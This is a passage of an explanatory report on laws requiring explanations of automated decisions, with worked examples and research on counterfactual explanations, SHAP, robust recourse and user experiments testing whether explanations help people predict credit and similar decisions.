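| Law | Trigger | Content owed | Must it state the effect of changed facts? | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Request after a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the decision's main elements | No | None in advance; authorities or courts afterwards |
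| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | The decision, the software's role and the person's rights; on request, details of the software and data | No | Attorney general, afterwards |
| Colorado, draft rules of August 2026 | As in the statute | Also the principal reasons, any score behind them and any automatic-denial factor | No, though a notice may reveal a cut-off | Draft requires accuracy; attorney general enforces afterwards |
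| California | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use, a general description; on request, how the system processed the person's data and how the business used the output | No | State authorities, afterwards |
| Australia | Software makes or substantially contributes to significant decisions | In the privacy policy, the kinds of data and decisions | No | Privacy regulator, afterwards |
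| Spain, 2021 amendment | Algorithms affect working conditions or access to jobs | To works councils, the parameters, rules and instructions | No, but the rules may reveal it | Labour inspectors or courts, afterwards |
| United Kingdom | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; on request, meaningful information about the logic | No | Data protection regulator or courts, afterwards |

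## Formal results on what explanations can predict

Firms can tell people more than the law requires, including how different facts would have changed a decision. Some methods generate these statements automatically, and others calculate how much each fact counted. Researchers have proved what several of these methods can and can't guarantee about how a system would decide if the facts changed. The guarantees are narrow because a short statement about a complicated system is also true of many other systems that would decide those changed cases differently.

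### Computing a counterfactual explanation

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual explanation by searching for the altered case *x′* that minimises this sum:

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real case, *f*(*x′*) is the score of the altered case, and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large if the altered case's score is far from *y′*. The second, the distance term, is large if the altered case differs a lot from the real one. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the method raises it until the altered case's score is close enough to *y′*.

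The distance term has to compare unlike things, such as euros and years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by that fact's typical spread among the people in the data, then add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over all facts of (size of the change ÷ typical spread)

Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median value. Suppose it is 10,000 euros for income and 4 years for credit history among the toy lender's applicants. If most applicants have no missed payments, the spread for missed payments is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so suppose the lender uses 0.8 instead.

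The refused applicant has an income of 38,000 euros, one missed payment and six years of credit history. The applicant has 40 points and needs 60. The table compares three ways to reach 60.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Income of 58,000 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |
| Income of 48,000 and no missed payment | 10 ÷ 10 + 1 ÷ 0.8 = 2.25 |
| 16 years of credit history | 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 |

The income change is the smallest, even when combinations of changes are considered. If λ is 0.01, the minimum is at an income of 53,000, which is 5 points short. At 0.1 it is at 57,500, and it approaches 58,000 as λ grows. The lender can then write, "With an income of 58,000 you would have been approved."

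This distance term tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few facts, which keeps the letter short. If the lender squared each change before adding, the nearest case would have an income of about 46,800, 8.8 years of history and 0.44 missed payments. Wachter and colleagues got similarly impossible values when they used squared distances with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test. Some counterfactuals gave students fractional or even negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When they allowed only those two values, the counterfactuals for both Black students in their five examples included being white. The students couldn't act on that, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

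### What one counterfactual guarantees

From the letter, a reader can be sure that the current system approves an applicant with an income of 58,000 and otherwise identical facts. If the search found the nearest approved case, the system must refuse every nearer one. A reader who knew the distance formula could then work out that the system would still refuse the applicant with a clean payment record (distance 1.25) or with an income of 48,000 (distance 1). The reader couldn't work out the outcomes of the other three altered cases from the first section, because they are all farther away than the approved one.

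Lenders are unlikely to send the distance formula with the letter. The second guarantee also often fails, because most methods find a close case that may not be the closest, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

For a complicated system, the letter doesn't even guarantee approval at an income of 59,000, because a system that approved 58,000 and refused 59,000 could produce the same letter. Readers will assume, usually rightly, that no lender behaves like this, but they know this from experience and not from the letter. In an earlier table, the income figure settled three of the six cases only because the reader already knew that the lender adds up points. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general result along these lines, that informative after-the-fact explanations exist only for simple functions.

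A lender could send several counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often be more helpful than the single nearest one, but someone has to choose the set. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) divides counterfactuals into necessary and sufficient reasons, and proves that necessary reasons are concise but don't always exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally too hard to compute except in restricted settings, such as systems whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts.

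### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that counterfactual explanations share with the principal reasons in US notices. One is that a person can act to change one recorded fact without affecting the others. The earlier example breaks this assumption, because taking a better-paid job resets the applicant's time with their employer. If the letter mentions only income, the applicant doesn't learn which other facts must stay the same for the advice to work.

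Another assumption is that the data give a fair scale for comparing different facts. Suppose a second lender uses the same toy formula and pass mark, but its applicants' incomes have a spread of 8,000 euros and their credit histories a spread of 5 years. A 20,000-euro raise is now at a distance of 2.5 and ten more years of history at a distance of 2, so this lender writes, "With 16 years of credit history you would have been approved." The two lenders make the same decision about every applicant but give this applicant different advice. Neither distance measures how hard it is to get a raise or to wait ten years.

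Explanations also rest on the assumption that the decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job just because a lender rewards long employment. A raise has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if another change is "nearer". A lender could give better advice if it knew about people's health, families and plans, but Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information would invade people's privacy.

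The last assumption is that the system is stable, gives a yes-or-no answer, and always responds to improvement in the same direction. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those with five or more. If the lender told an applicant to reach three years and they waited five to be safe, the lender would refuse them. Lenders also set interest rates, so their decisions aren't only yes or no. A letter may describe how to qualify for a loan without disclosing that the loan is expensive, and a borrower who wants a cheaper one can't work out from the letter what that would take. The lender could pick the rate that earns it the most and write the counterfactual for that rate.

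### Recourse as a list of possible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with part of the first problem by searching over actions. Their method looks for the cheapest action *a* that changes the decision:

minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approved and *a* being on the list of actions open to the person

Suppose the toy applicant can't erase the missed payment, can raise their income by at most 10,000 euros, and is willing to wait three years. Their highest possible score is 40 + 10 + 6 = 56 points, so the method finds no recourse. If they wait five years, they can reach exactly 60 points with an income of 48,000 euros and eleven years of history.

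A negative answer, such as "Nothing you can do within three years will lead to approval", is more informative for prediction than a counterfactual, because it settles every case on the list of allowed actions rather than one. Ustun and colleagues could give such answers because they worked with linear classifiers, which, like the toy lender, compare a weighted sum of facts with a pass mark. For these classifiers, an optimisation program can prove that no allowed action works. But if the lender underestimates how much the applicant could earn when drawing up the list, it may wrongly tell them that they have no chance.

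### How SHAP divides up a decision

SHAP, one of the best-known feature attribution methods, uses a rule from game theory that divides a team's winnings among the players.

1. Start with a comparison case, such as the average applicant, and note the system's output.
2. Replace the comparison facts with the real applicant's facts one at a time, and credit each fact with the change in output that it causes.
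3. Repeat this for every possible order of the facts.
4. Average each fact's credits over all the orders.

The toy lender's average applicant has an income of 50,000, no missed payments and ten years of history. This applicant scores 70 points, above the pass mark of 60, and is approved. Changing to the refused applicant's facts takes off 12 points for income, 10 for the missed payment and 8 for history. The table shows which fact turns the approval into a refusal for each order in which the facts can be changed.

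| Order of replacement | Points along the way | Fact that tips the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income, missed payment, history | 70, 58, 48, 40 | Income |
| Income, history, missed payment | 70, 58, 50, 40 | Income |
| Missed payment, income, history | 70, 60, 48, 40 | Income |
| Missed payment, history, income | 70, 60, 52, 40 | History |
| History, income, missed payment | 70, 62, 50, 40 | Income |
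| History, missed payment, income | 70, 62, 52, 40 | Missed payment |

Income tips the decision in four of the six orders and the other two facts in one each, so SHAP assigns 67 percent of the refusal to income and 17 percent to each of the others. In general, the value for fact *j* among *n* facts is as follows, in the form that Popoola and Sheppard (2026) give in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*:

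φ*ⱼ* = sum over all sets *S* of the other facts of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the system's average output when only the facts in *S* are fixed at the applicant's values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *j*. Twenty facts can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs usually estimate the values from samples.

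An applicant who reads that income made up 67 percent of the refusal might try to raise it to the average, but the US notice example showed that this isn't enough. The calculation also didn't include an income of 58,000, because with this comparison case it only combines the applicant's own values with the average ones.

SHAP is much more useful here if the lender applies it to the points instead of the decision. The order then makes no difference, and the values are −12, −10 and −8, the same shortfalls a US lender may use to pick its principal reasons. A reader who has the average applicant's facts and knows that the lender adds up points can work out the formula. For instance, a gap of 12,000 euros lowered the score by 12 points, so each 1,000 euros is worth one point.

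### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this success doesn't carry over to more flexible models. Two imaginary lenders illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both look only at income, and they have the same four applicants.

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | 28 | 48 |
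| 38,000 (the refused applicant) | 38 | 38 |
| 48,000 | 48 | 28 |
| 86,000 | 86 | 86 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

When a model uses only one fact, SHAP attributes the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average score to that fact. Both lenders would therefore report −12 for income. A raise of 10,000 euros would add 10 points at lender A and subtract 10 at lender B, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which lender is theirs. Common sense suggests lender A, but it is much less helpful for a fact such as the number of credit cards.

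The theorem applies to every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the system's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases. It is linear if it treats each fact separately whenever the system adds up the facts' separate effects. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method popular for neural networks.

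Two further conditions apply. First, the fact in question must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, and some comparison cases must lie outside the range the reader is asking about. Second, the class of models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, as lender B does. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough.

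Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule is guaranteed to detect a harmful raise at least 80 percent of the time, whatever the model, it can't also be guaranteed to recognise a helpful raise more than 20 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered "harmful" at random in 80 percent of cases would do equally well.

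This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models lenders use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of very simple curves, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, one of which contained credit applications, and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering a single fact by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. The data sets made up of ordinary tables were small, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often SHAP would mislead a bank's customers, but they show that the problem isn't confined to contrived models.

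The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which is why SHAP works on the toy lender's points. Very small changes are another exception. The gradient measures how steeply the output rises at the applicant's exact position, so it correctly shows whether a tiny change in a fact matters. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which fits a simple weighted formula to the system's answers near the case. In the experiments, LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better than SHAP on data in tables, but on images they too were close to guessing.

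The most reliable way around the theorem is to run the system on many altered cases. In one example with ten facts, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of the models that respond noticeably to a 5 percent change, with no false alarms. A lender can do this in moments, but an applicant can't submit that many applications.

Attributions can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if some of the features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and job grade carry nearly the same information. One model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on job grade, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change when the lender switches between them. An applicant could see "income" as the top reason one year and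 "job grade" the next, even though neither their circumstances nor the lender's accuracy in predicting repayment had changed.

Attributions can also mislead someone who wants to challenge a decision. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) summarises evidence that popular methods systematically give importance to features unrelated to the outcome the model is meant to predict. Popoola and Sheppard add that a firm can deliberately build a discriminatory model so that SHAP and LIME don't reveal the discrimination.

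### When the lender changes its system

As the first section showed, an applicant who follows a correct letter can still be rejected if the lender raises its pass mark to 65 in the meantime. Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to such changes because the distance term keeps the altered case as close as possible to the real one. An applicant who makes only the recommended change ends up exactly on the old boundary and will be rejected if the lender tightens its criteria at all.

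Researchers have responded with *robust recourse*, which is advice with a safety margin. The usual method takes a set of models the lender might switch to and finds the closest version of the applicant's case that a model picked at random from the set would approve with at least a chosen probability. Suppose the toy lender's next pass mark is equally likely to be 60, 62, 65 or 70.

| Chance of approval | Points needed | Income needed, other facts unchanged |
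|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 58,000 |
| 50% | 62 | 60,000 |
| 75% | 65 | 63,000 |
| 100% | 70 | 68,000 |

To be certain, the applicant needs a raise of 30,000 euros instead of 20,000. If the lender keeps the old pass mark, the extra 10,000 is unnecessary. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) measures this trade-off between how reliable the advice is and how much applicants must change, using standard data sets that include German consumer loans. Its new algorithm performs better when applicants want a high chance that the advice still holds, while an older one, ROAR, gives the best trade-off when they accept a lower chance.

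The extra effort falls more heavily on some people than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested three robust methods in 7,020 runs on 39 data sets. In each run, one model advised the people it had refused, they followed the advice, and a model trained on new data then judged them. Highly robust advice pushed people towards parts of the data where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, which tend to reflect how the majority lives. The advice took more effort to follow and became less varied, and disparities between groups grew.

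For example, a recent immigrant might qualify under the current model with a high income and a short credit history. If few past borrowers had that combination, some of the lender's possible future models may reject it. Robust advice would then be to build a long credit history, which takes years.

Ganesh and colleagues object that this approach puts the whole burden on applicants, even though the lender chooses the next model. They show that a lender can keep more of its earlier promises by choosing carefully among models, since several are usually about equally accurate. Unlike freezing the old model for each applicant, this lets the lender update its model with almost no loss of accuracy, though it will still break some promises.

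None of these methods protects against every change, because each guarantee covers only the set of models the method accounts for. Ganesh and colleagues focus on updates without an explicit shift in the population. A recession could easily push a lender's model outside the guaranteed set.

### When many applicants follow the same advice

A promise of acceptance can fail even if the scoring formula stays the same, because applicants may be competing with each other. Suppose ten people apply for four flats and the landlord picks those with the highest scores. The winners have 75, 70, 66 and 60 points, so the landlord correctly tells the other six that they needed 60. All six improve to exactly 60. If all ten people apply for the next four flats, three flats go to the people with 75, 70 and 66 points, and seven people tie for the last one. If the landlord draws lots, each of the six who improved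 has a one-in-seven chance of getting it.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies this situation and lets the decision-maker choose whom to advise and what score to recommend. If the landlord advised only one of the six and recommended 61 points, that person would certainly get a flat. If the landlord advised all six to reach 67, they would tie behind the top two and compete for the two remaining flats. Each would have to raise their score further, for a one-in-three chance. At most four of the six can succeed, whatever the landlord recommends.

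On four real and two synthetic data sets, Jabbari found that advice that accounted for the competition was significantly more reliable than advice based on the original threshold. Giving each person a separate target could make more of the advice succeed, but it required more total effort. A common target often gave a better balance of success and effort when the decision-maker aimed for a low or medium success rate.

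This problem is most serious for flats, jobs and university places, where only a fixed number of applicants can succeed. It matters less for a bank that can lend to everyone who qualifies. Where places are limited, an honest explanation would have to describe the applicant's chances, because nobody can state a score that guarantees success without knowing what the other applicants will do.

### Whether explanations can show that a decision was wrong

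The EU's Court of Justice tied explanations mainly to contesting decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a firm revoke a decision. Unlike recourse, which concerns the next decision, contestability concerns one already made.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that popular explanation methods do little for this purpose. They call a decision correct if it follows from the person's true probability of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, and the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. Suppose an applicant with an income of 38,000 euros is refused and learns that 38,010 would have been enough. If the applicant is right that ten euros shouldn't change the answer, then either the real refusal at 38,000 or the hypothetical approval at 38,010 is wrong, and the explanation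 doesn't show which.

LIME has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which suggests that the model's estimates are inaccurate somewhere near this case, but the refusal itself could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to keep the decision the same in nearly all similar cases.

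Under one proposal, three kinds of evidence would justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, the chance that a randomly chosen one is wrong about the case is at least about 30 percent. The second is a wrong fact in the file whose correction would change the outcome. The third is evidence the system never considered, such as the drafts and notes a student might show after software flags an essay as machine-written.

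To find out whether a wrong fact changed the decision, people need what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, which lets them run the system on a limited number of altered cases they choose. This would also help them predict decisions more than any explanation discussed above. The toy applicant could find the income threshold between 38,000 and 100,000, to the nearest thousand, with six yes-or-no queries by halving the range each time. They could then test the plan they have in mind, such as a new job with a particular salary, instead of the one the lender chose to describe.

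Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such access, because a right to explanation needn't be limited to current explanation methods. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. The Bayreuth court came closest when it ordered SCHUFA to recalculate a score without each item of data, but the court itself chose the altered cases. Firms would also object that queries reveal their models. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms to reject tools that reveal too much.

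### Matching methods to legal requirements

Legal researchers have asked which explanation methods would satisfy the law. The most comprehensive attempt to answer this is a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), they found that the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so. In an earlier paper, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors and other fiduciaries.

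In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars technical explanations, first in a questionnaire and then in interviews. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars also didn't know some of the explanations' technical properties, so a court might not notice that a plausible list of attributions doesn't imply anything about how the system would decide an altered case.

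*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. A legal expert grouped the Act's explanation duties into those requirements, and the researchers took the list of relevant properties from the literature. A high rank therefore shows that a method has features the Act seems to call for, but it doesn't show that a refused applicant who reads the explanation could predict anything.

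## Experiments on whether people predict better after an explanation

The formal results describe what a perfectly careful reader could work out from an explanation, but real readers forget, guess and make arithmetic mistakes. In controlled experiments with scoring and classification models, explanations have mostly improved people's predictions by a few percentage points or not at all, though a few have helped more.

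### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal ran the first experiments designed to isolate how much an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Their 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions in total about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, a task fairly close to credit scoring.

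The experiments compared LIME and Anchors with three other kinds of explanation. A prototype explanation shows the known case that the model rates as most similar to the one being explained. A decision boundary explanation shows the case being edited step by step until the model's output changes, much like a counterfactual explanation. The third kind combined LIME, Anchors, prototypes and decision boundaries.

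Participants predicted the model's answers for new cases and for altered versions of cases they could see, first without explanations and then with them. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same predictions once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
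| Accuracy without explanation | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the twenty changes, only LIME's gain on personal records and the prototype method's gain on altered cases were statistically significant. Measured from the average starting scores, their NSGs are about 0.38 and 0.26. But even if no explanation had any effect, about one result in twenty would be significant by chance, so two is not much evidence. The estimates are also imprecise. LIME's true gain on personal records could plausibly be from 2 to 20 points.

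LIME showed participants a weight for each important feature, so they could estimate what a change would do. Anchors instead named features that were enough to keep the answer the same. In one test, the network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors named only the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the network's answer when "bittersweet" became "teary" and a few other words changed. The Anchors explanation didn't apply to the new review because "bittersweet" was gone, and only 7 of 13 answers were right across all the methods. Similarly, a US notice that names only "length of credit history" doesn't tell applicants what the decision would be if that length changed.

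### Fewer inputs

An earlier set of experiments gave people the whole formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments about apartment prices in New York. Their simpler model was much like the toy lender's:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

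The model therefore prices an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. In the first experiment, some participants were given this model and others were given one with eight inputs. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only the inputs and the resulting prices. Participants studied ten apartments with their model's prices, then guessed what price it would give new ones. The two models gave the same rounded price for each ordinary apartment, so the groups differed only in how many inputs they saw and whether they saw the formula.

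Errors were smallest among people who saw the two-input formula and largest among people who saw the eight-input formula. The eight-input group did worse on average than people who saw no formula, even though their formula let them calculate every price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the eight-input comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

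The toy lender tables in earlier sections count the altered cases a careful reader could work out. This result implies that many real readers would work out fewer, especially when a decision depends on more than three inputs. It also supports the EU Court of Justice's view that giving someone a complex formula does not explain a decision to them.

Seeing a formula did not help people notice the model's mistakes either. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed this difference, which suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. An explanation can help people predict a system without helping them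 spot the errors they would need to find to contest a decision.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name a factor that contributed to the decision, much as US notices do. The study's 127 participants tried to predict whether an app would classify a driver as over the legal alcohol limit. The app used five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the driver had a full stomach.

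One group received counterfactual explanations, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another received causal explanations, for example, that John was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group learned only the app's decision. Everyone predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, seeing the right answer and any explanation after each one, and then predicted its decision in 40 new cases without help.

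| Group | Average accuracy over both rounds |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% |
| Decision only | 59.0% |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant 4.6 points over no explanation, an NSG of about 0.11. Causal explanations did not differ reliably from counterfactual explanations or from no explanation. Even the best group got more than a third of the cases wrong.

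The kind of fact affected accuracy more than the kind of explanation did. People predicted better when a case depended on gender or a full stomach, which have two possible values, than when it depended on weight, units or time. Practice improved their accuracy only on the two-valued facts. This happened in all three groups, including the one without explanations, so categories seem to make the system itself easier to learn. Accuracy was also lower for facts with more possible values.

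Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find advice about a credit score easier to understand when it uses "from bad to good" instead of "from 3.4 to 4.6". But such advice helps people predict decisions only if the lender also states where "good" begins. A lender that decided using three income bands would probably be easier to predict than one that used exact incomes, though it would treat people just above and just below a cut-off very differently.

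In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) again found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. Their 177 participants studied 16 explained cases and then predicted 16 new ones. About half worked with the alcohol app. The rest saw the same cases with unfamiliar labels, presented as decisions by an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. For example, body weight became "occupational exposure limit".

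Participants got 66 percent right for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals, where guessing would give 50 percent. The underlying logic was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what people already believed about drinking. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped.

In a further experiment with 184 people, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision the apps made. People now predicted the alcohol app less accurately than the chemical app, even after studying 16 of its reversed decisions with explanations. Loan applicants also have beliefs about how lenders behave, such as that a higher income always helps, and these will help them predict most lenders' decisions. But if a model does something unexpected, such as penalising people who have been in their job for over five years, applicants may still expect the opposite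 after reading an accurate explanation.

### Ranges and several examples

Some newer counterfactual methods describe a region of approved cases instead of a single one. The toy lender could write, "We approve anyone with an income of at least 54,000, at least eight years of credit history and no more than one missed payment." Someone who only just meets all three conditions has exactly 60 points, which is enough for approval, so the statement is true of everyone who meets them. It covers far more cases than "With an income of 58,000 you would have been approved", but a reader could wrongly conclude that an income of 58,000 with six years of history isn't enough.

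VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, ran an experiment with 252 lay people. Explanations that used regions gave people a significantly better measured understanding of a decision system than explanations that used single points. That comparison did not include people who received no explanation.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 participants work with a model that predicted house prices. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals with ranges. Participants first saw the model's price, along with any explanation, and estimated the house's actual price. Those who saw ranges came significantly closer than those who received no explanation.

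Participants then saw new houses without the model's price or an explanation, and guessed what the model would predict. No group did significantly better than any other, so by this test none of the three explanations worked. People who had seen ranges were nevertheless more willing to let the model decide for them when they had full information about a house. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve understanding of the model, but they base this on participants' estimates of true prices rather than on this test.

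The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Predicting an exact price from memory is harder than judging whether someone qualifies, and an applicant can keep a letter and consult it again. Still, the results give no strong reason to expect that ranges would make applicants much better at predicting a lender's decisions.

Refused applicants also have to turn what they learn into a plan. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked people to act as career counsellors for students a company had turned down for an internship. A simple model scored the students on four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star, to get the student accepted as soon as possible.

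Some refusals came with a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have been enough. Others came with *reason codes*, a ranked list of the three most important skills. This list resembles the principal reasons in a US notice, except that it ranked skills by their weight in the model, not by how far the student fell short.

The analysis of the first experiment included 100 participants. Their plans succeeded 78.5 percent of the time with a counterfactual and 77.2 percent with reason codes, not a significant difference. The model would have accepted every student who followed the counterfactual exactly, so all the failures with counterfactuals came from participants who chose something else. Some of them wanted to save time and wrongly expected extra courses in other skills to make up for the ones they skipped.

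The counterfactual also led people to choose slower plans when a faster one was available. When the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters but another successful plan took only two, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with reason codes. The model had no information about the timetable, just as a lender has little information about which changes an applicant can make quickly.

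In another experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues gave people two counterfactuals instead of one. This led to more successful applications than reason codes did, although the plans still took longer when the timetable was unfavourable. The result gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' preference for a varied set of counterfactuals. But none of these experiments included a group that got no explanation, so they don't show how much either kind of explanation helped.

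### Felt and measured understanding

People often prefer one explanation to another that helps them just as much. The table sets their opinions beside the difference in results.

| Experiment | Opinion | Advantage of the better-liked explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Satisfaction of 27.8 with counterfactual and 22.8 with causal explanations | 2.2 points of accuracy, not significant |
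| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, first experiment | 74% preferred counterfactuals to reason codes | 1.3 points of success, not significant |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, second experiment | 76% preferred feature attributions to reason codes | 1.8 points of success, not significant |

These figures can't be combined into one measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because satisfaction and correct predictions are on different scales. A more direct test is whether the same person predicts better after an explanation they rate highly. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its answer. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct predictions on altered cases. For personal records, a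 rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, so a modest link remains possible.

The gap between how well people think they understand a system and how well they can predict it can be more harmful when they rely on the system's advice. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for insulin doses. People who saw explanations in the form of contrasting rules reported understanding the app better than people who saw none, but they were no better at predicting it and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

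People's sense of their own understanding is sometimes accurate. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, regions improved felt understanding and confidence as well as measured understanding. Celar and Byrne's participants were more confident about the alcohol app than the chemical app, and were also more accurate about it. Confidence seems to reflect people's knowledge of a subject more closely than what they learned from an explanation.

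Researchers have relied heavily on participants' opinions to evaluate explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites reviews that found that many studies of explanation methods used questionnaires to measure satisfaction, trust and confidence. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that measured understanding by asking people whether they had understood. Differences in method also make results hard to compare. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for understanding, trust and performance, and attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers had measured them.

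A regulator could easily repeat the mistake by asking refused borrowers whether they found their letters clear and helpful. Borrowers would probably rate "With an income of 58,000 you would have been approved" highly, but the regulator would still not know whether they could predict the effect of clearing a missed payment.

### How a real refusal differs

The participants in these experiments were students or paid online volunteers, and none had their own application at stake. Upadhyay and colleagues paid a bonus of at most ten cents for each successful plan. Someone who needs a loan may read a letter much more carefully, or may be too worried to read it well, so the results could be too low or too high for real applicants. Real applicants also know things about their own finances that no experimenter gives them.

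Recent experiments about loans often give participants the role of loan officer. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decided with an AI system's help whether a loan application deserved approval. These experiments test whether explanations help a loan officer judge borrowers, so they don't show whether explanations help a borrower predict the lender's decision. Experiments can also use language models in place of human readers, but the models can bypass the explanation, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

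Refused applicants usually get one letter about one decision. Warren and colleagues showed each participant 40 decisions with the right answers, and Celar and Byrne showed 16, so even participants without explanations could learn from examples, which applicants rarely see. The explanations were also often more informative than the law requires, since the LIME explanations included weights and the counterfactuals included exact values.

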